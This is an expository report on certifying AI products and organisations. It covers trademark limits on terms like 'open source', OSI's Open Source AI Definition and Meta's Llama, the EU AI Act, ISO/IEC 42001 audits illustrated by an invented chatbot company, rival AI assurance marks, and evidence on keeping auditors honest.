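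Showing that a description has become a mark takes a lot of evidence. A veterinary association had used "Veterinary Technician Specialist" since 1995 and submitted examples from people it had certified, but the board refused registration because none of this showed that pet owners associated the phrase with the association's standards.

The cases of gruyere and tequila suggest that a name is easier to control when regulations and buyers already tie it to a place and its owner oversees who uses it. French and Swiss cheesemakers failed to register "Gruyere" in the United States. American food rules define gruyere by features such as its holes, fat and age, and shops had long sold large quantities from elsewhere under that name. The Swiss cheesemakers own a logo that contains the words "Le Gruyère", so they can stop a Wisconsin dairy from copying the logo, but not from selling gruyere. The Mexican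 council that certifies tequila defeated a similar challenge to registering "tequila". US rules had reserved the name for Mexican spirits since 1973, the council could show that it had approved other companies' uses of the word, and 55% of people in its survey believed that tequila was made in Mexico.

Much like "gruyere", "AI" names a category, and thousands of firms use it without asking anyone. "AI-free" directly describes what a product lacks, so an examiner would probably treat "Certified AI-Free" as the board treated the mark in the gorilla case. A scheme could register a distinctive logo that includes those words, much as the Authors Guild uses a logo for human-written books, but any publisher could still print "AI-free" in plain type.

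A less descriptive name, such as Energy Star, avoids the problem, but the scheme owner would have to pay to teach shoppers what it means. Shoppers already have some idea of what "AI-free" means, but a mark called "Kestrel" would need explaining.

### "Open source" without a trademark

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, has spent more than 25 years defending a term it doesn't own. A group of programmers adopted "open source" in 1998 as a more businesslike name for free software, whose code anyone may use, study, change and share. One of them, Bruce Perens, applied to register the phrase as a trademark through Software in the Public Interest, the non-profit behind the Debian operating system. He paid the fee himself, according to Tech Monitor's *Open Source Initiative gives up on trademark*. When he left the organisation, he assigned the application to Eric Raymond, his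 co-founder at OSI, but Software in the Public Interest maintained that it still owned the mark.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) announced in *OSI Launch* that its mission would be to "own and defend" the "open source" trademark, but in June 1999 it admitted that the application had lapsed. Its *Announcement of "OSI Certified" Open Source Mark* (1999) said there was virtually no chance of registering the phrase because it was too descriptive and so many people had adopted it.

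OSI instead introduced a certification mark, "OSI Certified", for software under a licence it had approved. It advised buyers to look for the mark or read the licence, and not to buy software labelled open source that didn't meet OSI's definition. OSI would rely on "market pressure" to govern use of the phrase "open source" itself.

Mitchell doubts that the phrase "open source" could ever have belonged to OSI. He found it on a mailing list from 1993 and in a 1996 press release, and computer marketers had favoured the word "open" for even longer. OSI has since registered its own name and "Open Source Initiative Approved License", but the certificate for its name disclaims any exclusive right to "open source" on its own.

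Market pressure nevertheless worked quite well for software. Most buyers were programmers who could read a licence, knew the rules and complained loudly about breaches, much like the observant customers who support kosher certification. OSI's task was also manageable because it judged licences rather than programs, and thousands of programs can share one licence.

OSI's lack of a trademark on "open source" still comes up in arguments. In 2025 the software firm 37signals called a product open source although its licence didn't meet OSI's definition. The firm's co-founder, David Heinemeier Hansson, argued that OSI had failed to get the trademark because people already used the term in other ways. Open Path's *OSI really did initiate open source* disputes that history. Whoever is right about the 1990s, OSI had no registered trademark it could use to settle the dispute over the product.

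### What the definition of open source AI requires

This arrangement worked less well for AI models because a licence reveals much less about a model than about ordinary software. A programmer who has a program's source code can change almost anything in it. A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody can tell from the weights how the model came to behave as it does. OSI therefore had to decide what people need to modify a model, and published the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024.

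The text on the Open Source Initiative's site starts with the freedoms to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make them practical, a developer has to release:

- the weights and other parameters, under terms that OSI has approved;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences;
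- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The information about data must contain a complete description of all the data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and labelled it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or for sale, and say where to get it. It doesn't have to hand over data it can't legally share.

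The exception for data was the main compromise. The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of medical AI. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, but it can describe them in enough detail for another hospital to assemble a similar set. Copyright raises the same difficulty, because a country's law may let a developer train on a text but not redistribute it. OSI thought that requiring developers to release all the data would have shrunk open source AI to a tiny niche.

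The definition has gaps as a test. It doesn't specify how similar two systems must be to count as substantially equivalent, and retraining a large model to find out would be very expensive. OSI's answers explaining the definition also require developers to share any data they are free to pass on, which goes further than the definition's requirement to list public data and where to find it. A certifier would need to know which requirement to enforce.

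No one certifies AI systems against the definition, however. While drafting it, volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. OSI emphasized that these results were not certifications and that it would continue to review only legal documents, not individual AI systems. Reviewing only legal documents suited software, but no one can tell from a legal document whether a developer has described all of its training data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, a broadly favourable review by a think tank that has worked with OSI, concludes that someone will have to check the actual systems.

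### Too weak, too strict or too self-important

Some critics think a model isn't open source unless outsiders can get all of its training data. Without the data, outsiders can't reproduce the model or look for the cause of a bias, and the developer can make the dataset sound better than it is. The German Open Source Business Alliance endorsed the Open Source Initiative's definition, but wrote in its statement on the Initiative's list of supporters that fully open data would be a better foundation, though not always a practical one.

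Others object to having a single threshold. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro that OSI had taken a "one size fits all" approach instead of defining a spectrum (*New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*). Under the definition, a developer that publishes its weights and most of its code gets no more credit than one that publishes nothing. A spectrum would reward partial openness, but it would also let every firm claim some degree of openness.

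Mitchell points out in *Open Source When We Say So* that the definition of open source AI requires "OSI-approved" terms, so granting the four freedoms isn't enough. A model under a new licence that lets people do anything they like isn't open source AI until OSI has approved the licence. OSI's older definition for software never mentioned OSI, so a new licence could be open source before OSI had reviewed it. After failing to get control of the phrase "open source" through the trademark office, OSI made its own approval part of the AI definition. But firms can ignore that requirement as easily as the rest of the definition.

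### Meta keeps the label

Meta ignored the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Heise's *Open Source Initiative presents AI definition* explains that Meta's licence for Llama requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Meta also has not disclosed the training data. Either would be enough for Llama to fail the definition. Meta replied in 2024 that no single definition of open source AI existed and that older ones didn't fit modern models.

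Meta's position has some merit. Very few companies have 700 million users, and everyone else can download and adapt a capable model at no charge. OSI objects that a developer who builds on Llama depends on Meta's permission and can't find out what went into the model. They disagree about whether the established meaning of "open source" should carry over to AI, and OSI has no legal power to decide that for anyone else.

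Stefano Maffulli, then head of the OSI, told Davies for the Euronews report *What is open source AI?* that talks with Meta had led nowhere. He also said that Google and Microsoft had stopped using "open source" for models that weren't fully open. This is one side's account, but it fits Google's practice at the time of calling its Gemma models "open" rather than "open source".

The term "open-washing", for describing a model as more open than it is, predates OSI's definition of open source AI. In a 2024 paper, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University examined 45 text and image generators, assessing elements such as data, code, documentation and licence separately. As DataEthics.eu recounts, they found that developers widely used "open source" for models that were at best "open weight", meaning that people could download the weights but learn little about the training. Those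 systems are now old, and the survey is best read as a record of how developers used the term before OSI's definition.

Since then, some labels have changed more than the definition has. The OSPO Alliance (2025) published slides that January that describe version 1.0 as "a conversation starter" and propose a timetable for revising it. A working group would collect major problems during 2025, and OSI would fix them by the last quarter of 2026. OSI's website still presents version 1.0. According to the slides, none of the top commercial models met the definition. The slides also include a request for supporters to correct people who call Llama open source.

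Organisations that have endorsed the definition include Mozilla, SUSE and EleutherAI, the group that developed Pythia. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open technology for development, planned to draw on it when updating its own standard. The definition has respectable support, but few of the companies whose labels caused the problem have endorsed it.

Mistral, which had also called its models open source, switched to "open weight", according to DataEthics.eu. OpenAI also used "open-weight" for the gpt-oss models it released in August 2025, although "oss" commonly stands for "open source software". Meta kept "open source" for Llama. The makers of OLMo, which had passed the volunteers' check, changed its label from "open source" to "open weight" and then to "fully open". Apertus, a Swiss model with published training code and data scripts, has one of the better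 claims to being called open source.

So OSI's pressure had some effect. "Open weight" describes most of these models more accurately, and a buyer can check the label by downloading the weights. But if even the makers of a model that qualifies as open source prefer another phrase, "open source" has become less useful for telling models apart.

### What the label is worth under the AI Act

The term also has legal consequences in Europe. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from preparing the technical documentation it otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a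 public summary of the model's training data.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Meta reports that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25. The most capable models therefore gain little from the exemption, whatever their makers call them. Heise adds that providers who charge for the use of a model can't claim the exemption either.

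The Act's conditions are looser than OSI's in one respect, because they don't require the training code or a full account of the data. Mixtral, which failed the volunteers' check, has public weights and a standard open-source licence, so a model released on the same terms could probably qualify under the Act. The two are closer on licences. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences with restrictions that depend on the number of users, and Llama's 700-million clause is such a restriction.

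A developer can't gain the exemption just by printing "open source" on its website, since regulators will look at the licence and at what it has published. But it benefits if regulators come to share its view of the term. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives informing regulators as one reason for having a definition, and Maffulli told Davies that he expected the definition to influence them. If the EU adopted OSI's requirements for data and code, many open-weight models would lose the exemption. Their makers therefore have a reason to resist the definition even if no customer has asked about it.

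Meta also has commercial reasons to use the open-source label. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, and that Meta can then more easily build other people's improvements into its products. Developers are more likely to contribute to something they regard as open source, so the label helps Meta attract their unpaid work.

### A registered mark against a common word

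OSI could have sued Meta if the company had put OSI's registered logo on Llama, but Meta used only the words "open source", so OSI had to try persuading the company instead.

*Keeping Promises* (Heavner and Segers, 2025) describes several such disputes over marks that American certifiers have won. An owner can record its mark with US customs, which then looks out for goods that carry it falsely. In 2017 customs officers seized 29,008 gas canisters that carried the UL mark although UL had not yet certified that model. The importer pointed out that UL certified the canisters later, but a court held that the marks were counterfeit because the canisters were not certified when they arrived.

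UL also acted against Space Chariot, which advertised hoverboards as UL-certified before UL had published a standard for them. A judge ordered the company to stop using the mark. The judge refused to let marshals seize the stock without warning, because UL had no evidence that the company would hide it. In another case, a halal certifier withdrew its certificate from a meat company that had stopped sending production reports. The company left the mark on its packaging, and a court ordered it to stop using the mark before any trial. The certifier had to provide a $95,000 bond in case it lost. In the EU, a mark's owner can also claim compensation on behalf of the firms that use the mark honestly.

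Misusing a common term can still be false advertising. In 2021 a federal court in California found that a company had advertised falsely by calling database software "free and open source" when the licence on the underlying code restricted its sale. An appeal court upheld the decision the following year. But the plaintiff was the maker of the original database, not OSI, and a plain licence restriction is easier to judge than how much training data a developer must describe. Mitchell argues that OSI would generally struggle to prove deception, because it would have to show that buyers understand the term as OSI does, and it has been reluctant to survey them.

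| What the body can do | Against misuse of its registered mark | Against misuse of a common word |
|---|---|---|
| Stop imports | Record the mark, so that customs can seize the goods | Nothing, because it has no mark to record |
| Go to court | Sue as the owner | Usually leave it to a competitor or regulator |
| Prove its case | Show unauthorised use that is likely to confuse or deceive | Show what buyers think the word means, and that the claim misled them |
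| Recover money | Claim damages | Seldom anything for itself |
| Act without a court | Withdraw permission to use the mark | Criticise the firm and ask others to do the same |

A body that wants to certify AI agents should therefore choose a distinctive name or logo and register it before the scheme becomes well known. It can use "AI agent" in the standard and in the statement of what the mark certifies without owning the term.

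## Checking a claim and granting a certificate

The owner of a registered mark for AI agents still has to decide how applicants will show that they meet its standard. ISO and IEC publish rules for organisations that check this. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of products, services and processes, such as software that files invoices. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 17011 applies to the accreditation bodies that assess both kinds of certifier.

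Readers of an advertisement can easily miss whether a certificate covers a product or a management system. A company with a certified management system can truthfully say it holds a certificate even if nobody outside the company has ever tested what it sells.

### From application to certificate

Brightwell, an invented company with 60 employees, sells a chatbot that answers bank customers' questions. It wants a certificate for how it manages AI, so its certifier follows ISO/IEC 17021-1. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017), a national edition with the same text, sets out the process.

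Brightwell first proposes a scope, which determines the activities and sites the auditors will examine. The scope could be the whole company, or it could cover the chatbot but not an AI tool Brightwell uses to screen job applicants. Brightwell must also say which relevant work it outsources and whether a consultant helped set up its system. The certifier then considers whether it has the expertise for the job, and must give reasons if it turns Brightwell down.

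The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read Brightwell's documents and talk to staff, mainly to find out whether the company is ready for the second. They also warn the company of anything that could count as a failure later. In the second stage, they interview staff, watch them work and read records to find out whether the company does what its documents say. For example, if Brightwell's procedure requires a manager to approve a risk assessment before each new version of the chatbot goes live, the auditors can pick some versions and ask to see the approvals.

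Auditors can't check everything, so the result depends partly on luck. Suppose Brightwell released 40 versions last year and skipped the risk assessment for four of them. An auditor who checks five versions at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. Checking 15 versions reduces the chance to 14%. The auditors must remind the client at the closing meeting that they saw only a sample, and they must repeat this in the audit report.

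If the auditors find a missing assessment, they record a nonconformity, a failure to meet a specific requirement. They have to cite their evidence, and they can't soften the finding by calling it an "opportunity for improvement". They also can't suggest the cause or the solution, presumably because they would later be judging their own advice. Brightwell has to work out what went wrong and propose a correction.

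A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the whole system can do its job, and the certifier must verify that Brightwell has corrected it before granting a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept Brightwell's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have known faults.

The auditors recommend a result, but someone else at the certifier must make the decision. This gives some protection against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client, although the auditor and the decision-maker work for the same firm, which the client pays.

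The certificate names the company, its sites, the edition of the standard, the scope, the certifier and the expiry date. The audit report normally stays confidential, so a bank considering the chatbot won't see what the auditors found unless Brightwell shares their findings. But the bank can ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid and what it covers.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit in each of the first two years, the first within 12 months of its decision to certify, and does a renewal audit in the third. Between visits, Brightwell has to report changes that could affect its management system. The standard's examples include new owners, new key managers and major changes to procedures. They don't include a new language model behind the chatbot, so Brightwell could probably replace the model without telling the certifier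 if it followed its own procedure for doing so.

### Testing the product instead

If Brightwell wanted a certificate for the chatbot itself, its certifier would follow ISO/IEC 17065. The steps are similar: an application, an evaluation, a decision by people who took no part in the evaluation, and usually some surveillance. But the evaluation checks the product against requirements for that product. For the draft definition of "AI agent", this would mean running the trials, reading the log of each step and finding out whether the product finished 80% of its tasks.

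The scheme owner decides how often to repeat the tests. For an online chatbot, a certifier could open an ordinary customer account and run some trials without warning. The certifier would then detect a change of model much sooner than through an annual visit, and the company would find it harder to prepare a special version for the test.

ISO and IEC are revising these rules, and DIN (2026) opened the final draft of a new ISO/IEC 17065 for public comment until 28 October. The draft doesn't require a certifier to offer every type of certification, according to the listing by EVS, the Estonian standards body (*prEN ISO/IEC 17065*, 2026). A certifier that has tested toasters for years may therefore have no experience with language models, so a buyer needs to know which kinds of certification its accreditation covers.

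Accreditors assess a certifier's staff and procedures, and sometimes send observers to watch an audit. Accreditation isn't compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it isn't necessarily disreputable. A new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has replaced the two international associations that coordinated accreditors' work.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Brightwell's certificate would be for ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system in any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. The organisation needs an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality. An organisation can leave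 out a control if it justifies the omission.

The standard doesn't set a minimum level of performance. Brightwell might aim for its chatbot to answer 95% of questions correctly, while a competitor aims for 70%. Both can get a certificate if they measure their results and act when they miss their targets. A bank would learn from the certificate that Brightwell has a procedure for dealing with wrong answers, but not how many wrong answers to expect.

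An organisation doesn't have to sell AI to be certified. Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, describes an Australian certifier's early client, Revio, which advises other companies on cybersecurity and AI risk. Revio's founder said the company didn't want to ask clients to do something it hadn't done itself. This is a sensible reason to seek a certificate, but it is unrelated to the quality of a model.

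A large company's certificate may also cover only some of its services. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use language models. It did not cover Rekognition, AWS's image-recognition service, so Rekognition customers could not have relied on it. AWS completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, which means the auditors recorded no failures in what they examined. The result does not measure how well the models perform.

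ISO had no part in issuing the AWS certificate, because it doesn't certify anyone or accredit certifiers. It also doesn't let companies use its logo to show that they hold a certificate. The term "ISO-certified" can therefore mislead readers into thinking that ISO has inspected the company.

Nobody seems to have an official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's survey for 2024 lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. But ISO/IEC 42001 isn't among the 16 standards in the results reproduced by the certifier GlobalSTD in *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). Figures for certifiers are also incomplete. Lagonsin reported that the joint accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four for ISO/IEC 42001 by September 2026, but other accreditors have their own lists.

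ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* recommends checking a certificate in CertSearch, an international database, or asking the certifier or accreditor directly. CertSearch includes only accredited certificates, so a missing entry gives a buyer reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the certificate is fake.

### Who may audit an AI management system

An auditor who has spent years checking factories' quality records may know little about machine learning. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). The final draft, circulated some months earlier, calls for knowledge of AI techniques, the relevant law and the client's line of business (ISO, 2025). Because one person may not have all this knowledge, the draft allows an audit team to share it. A team auditing Brightwell would need to understand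 both language software and banking.

ISO and IEC list the subjects that auditors must know, but they let each certifier decide how well its own auditors must know them. Two accredited certifiers could therefore set quite different entry tests for their staff, and an accreditor would have to judge whether both tests were good enough.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more definite. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or do their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessments". Its staff may teach public courses if they stick to general information. The certifier also needs insurance or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers losses when a client breaches its organisational duties under the standard, but not harm from a faulty AI product.

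Certifiers base the length of an audit first on how many people work on the client's AI systems, then adjust it for other factors. If 25 of Brightwell's 60 employees work on them, the calculation starts from 25. Headcount is a reasonable way to estimate how many interviews the auditors need, but a poor guide to how much harm a system could do, since three people can run a chatbot with millions of users. In that case, whether the audit was long enough would depend largely on the adjustments.

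### Rewriting "certified AI chatbot"

After Brightwell gets its certificate, its marketing department puts "certified AI chatbot" on the website. This is misleading because the auditors looked at how the company manages the chatbot, and nobody has certified the chatbot itself.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to have enforceable agreements that stop clients from implying that a management-system certificate applies to a product or service. Clients also can't put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging. ISO (2003) was already telling companies in a leaflet not to advertise such certificates as product guarantees.

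A company may put a written statement on packaging if it names the company, the standard and the certifier, and refers to the management system. According to European Accreditation's *Product References Primary Packaging* (2017), European accreditors agreed that year that a company could print such a statement even on a milk bottle, which touches the product, as long as the statement was not about the milk. For a software company, a web page that describes a chatbot serves much the same purpose as packaging. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, gives its clients separate rules for websites and reminds them that its mark covers their management system and not their products.

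The table shows what Brightwell's certificate would support.

| Claim | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| "Certified AI chatbot" | No. Nobody has certified the chatbot. |
| "ISO-certified" | No. ISO doesn't certify companies, and the phrase doesn't name a standard. |
| "Our chatbot meets ISO/IEC 42001" | No. The standard contains requirements for organisations. |
| "From a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023" | Partly. It is true of the company, but a reader may assume that it covers the chatbot's quality. |
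| "Independently tested for accuracy" | No. The auditors examined Brightwell's procedures and records. |

Some certifiers give clients approved wording. Amtivo's *Rules on claims you can make regarding certification* includes a sentence that names the company, the standard, the certifier and the accreditor. Brightwell could adapt it to say: "Brightwell's AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 by [certifier], which is accredited by [accreditor]. The certificate covers how we develop and support our banking chatbot, but not the accuracy of its answers."

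The last sentence goes further than the rules require, but it covers the point a bank is most likely to get wrong. The second sentence would be false if Brightwell had left the chatbot out of the scope. If the company also wants to advertise accuracy, it needs a separate claim with its own evidence, such as "answered 91% of 2,000 customer questions correctly in our March 2026 test". This first-party claim would be more useful to the bank than the word "certified".

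### Why the certificate doesn't satisfy the AI Act

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fully fit the final law. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and their management systems have different overall objectives.

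ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, usually on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in every hundred. The company that sells it might see a small risk to its business, because few of those applicants will ever find out, but the harm to each of them is the loss of a job.

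ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to assess effects on individuals, including the applicants, but leaves it considerable freedom to decide how much those effects matter. The Act's quality management system is meant to ensure that each high-risk product meets legal requirements, whatever the company's own objectives. The Commission's conclusion therefore seems right, even though a company with a good ISO/IEC 42001 system might behave well under either approach.

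European experts have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for Article 17 of the AI Act. It was the first of the Act's standards to reach public enquiry, as the law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. An annex matches its requirements to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should be able to adapt its existing procedures. But it can't expect regulators to presume that it complies with Article 17 because it has that certificate.

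### Marks with their own criteria

With ISO/IEC 42001, committees write the requirements, separate certifiers apply them, and accreditors assess the certifiers. In several other AI schemes, one organisation has more than one of these roles.

The engineers' association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, which it calls a global mark of ethical and trustworthy AI. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™*, the mark's criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE wrote the criteria and owns the mark. It also certifies professionals under the same name, so a buyer who sees "CertifAIEd" needs to check whether it refers to a system or to a person who works on one.

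BSI votes on ISO standards as Britain's national body and is also a certifier. In October 2026 it launched three schemes, which cover high-risk biometrics (such as face recognition), the performance of large language models, and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language-model scheme comes closest to what Brightwell's customers want to know, because it concerns performance. BSI has several logos, and its guidelines (BSI, 2022) reserve "Certified" for management systems and "Assured" for assessment schemes that BSI owns, a distinction few buyers are likely to know.

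The American bureau that once decided what counted as a paid newspaper, now called the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), has also moved into AI. On 29 October 2026 its British counterpart, ABC, announced a partnership with AAM to offer ethical AI certification to media and advertising organisations. Both have long experience of checking publishers' records, but responsible use of AI is harder to audit because it has no unit comparable to a paid copy.

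The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) deliberately kept its "C" (for "core") certification narrow. In a sponsored interview, Nikkei Business' *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*, JDLA's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, said an applicant must know which AI it uses, have a team to deal with risks, assess those risks and respond to them. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the scheme doesn't examine internal audits or management reviews, which should make it more manageable for small companies. Matsuo also suggested that after an incident, a certified company could explain that it had known what AI it was using and had controls in place. That may be true, but customers harmed by the incident might want to know why the controls had failed.

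Applicants first get help from consulting firms that JDLA has registered and that are also JDLA members. JDLA then examines the applicants and awards the certificate. The consulting firms have an interest in seeing their clients pass, but this isn't the arrangement that ISO/IEC 42006 forbids, because JDLA doesn't give the advice itself.

AIQA Global, a company in Chicago that rates how other companies govern AI, launched a "Certified Product Seal" on 5 November 2026. Its announcement, *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026), presents the seal as a way for buyers to check how a company runs the AI in its product. That is reasonable to certify, but a buyer could easily take "certified product" to mean that the product works well. Certifiers of management systems keep their marks off products to avoid this confusion.

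| Scheme | What it examines | Who examines it | Whose criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A separate certifier | ISO and IEC |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Ethical criteria for AI systems, and professionals' skills | Assessors within IEEE's programme | IEEE |
| BSI schemes | Biometrics, language-model performance or product risk management | BSI | BSI, as scheme owner |
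| ABC and AAM | AI practices in media and advertising | The two auditors | The auditors' joint programme |
| JDLA "C" | Four core parts of a company's AI governance | JDLA | JDLA |
| AIQA seal | How a company runs the AI in a product | AIQA Global | AIQA Global |

IEEE, JDLA and AIQA Global each write the criteria, own the mark and control who gets it, as does BSI for the schemes it owns. American trademark law allows this. An organisation with this control can revise its test quickly when the technology changes, but it can also lower the requirements if too few applicants pass. A certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 can apply the standard leniently but can't change its requirements.

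Before relying on one of these marks, a buyer should at least be able to read the full criteria and find out whether anyone outside the organisation reviews its decisions. If the criteria are secret, the buyer has to trust the organisation's reputation, and most of these organisations are new to the subject.

### Skills, access and agreed methods

Even an honest scheme needs people who can check claims. This work is part of AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and includes certification. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thought this figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI. That would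 take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so it is better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

Independent checkers made up only a small part of this market. The roadmap identified shortages of skilled people, access to the systems they need to examine, and agreed ways to judge the quality of their work. The government planned to bring experts together to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, and to set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

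The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026. BSI's October schemes have added to the tests on offer since the roadmap came out, and ISO/IEC 42006, published shortly before it, lists the subjects that certifiers' auditors must know. But the standard doesn't provide training, and people who understand both auditing and machine learning can often find work with AI developers instead.

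Access is harder to arrange if Brightwell built its chatbot on another company's language model. Brightwell's agreement with its certifier obliges it to open its records and make its staff available, but the model's supplier has made no such promise. The auditors can ask how Brightwell chose the supplier and tested the model, but they can't inspect the training data or interview the people who built the model. The certifier can still certify Brightwell's management system without that access, but it couldn't certify a claim that the model had trained only on licensed data.

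Agreed methods matter most for product tests. Two competent laboratories could test the same chatbot and report 91% and 78% correct answers if one used easier questions or accepted vaguer answers. When the European Commission reviews draft standards for the AI Act, it checks for reproducible tests and for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A scheme for language-model performance would similarly have to specify how to select the questions, how many to ask and who marks the answers. It would also need to replace the questions regularly, since a developer that knew them in advance could train its model to pass.

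## Keeping certifiers honest

A scheme can specify its test in detail and still issue false certificates. The firm that wants the certificate usually chooses the certifier and pays its fee, so a certifier that refuses a certificate loses business. Suppose Brightwell pays £10,000 a year. Refusing it would cost the certifier about £30,000 over the usual three years, and more if other clients heard about it and moved to a more lenient certifier. If a wrongly granted certificate has a 2% chance of causing a scandal that costs the certifier £1 million in lost business, the expected loss is only £20,000. The certifier therefore gains by being lenient, even without the bribes in Strausz's model of honest certification.

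Accreditors are meant to prevent this, but certifiers pay them too. The best evidence on what works comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the factory's air and water. From the start, the rules have required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off firms that file false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

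Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit results were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and changed four things for that group:

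- A random draw decided which auditor each factory got.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

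Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit readings wrongly put a factory within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below that limit. In the reformed group, the share of false passes was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%.

Factories in the reformed group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that their average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a factory in the middle of the ranking cleaner than about 58% of factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit.

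In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for factories in both groups. These firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of any one change, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the accuracy bonuses helped on their own, but they didn't randomise the bonuses separately, so that evidence is weaker. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take money from the factory. Repeat checks do less good if factories choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts customers. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the work properly for 24,000 rupees.

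A voluntary certification scheme would lack two things that Gujarat had. The law there required these factories to submit an audit under threat of closure, and a regulator could punish factories that an honest audit exposed. Even so, about three in ten factories in the sample didn't submit an audit each year. Under a voluntary scheme, a firm that dislikes an honest certifier can usually do without the mark.

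### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe, an American organisation, sold websites a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. In a 2011 paper, the economist Benjamin Edelman used data from 2006 to compare sites that had the seal with sites that didn't. He relied on ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and recorded problems such as spyware and spam. By that measure, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

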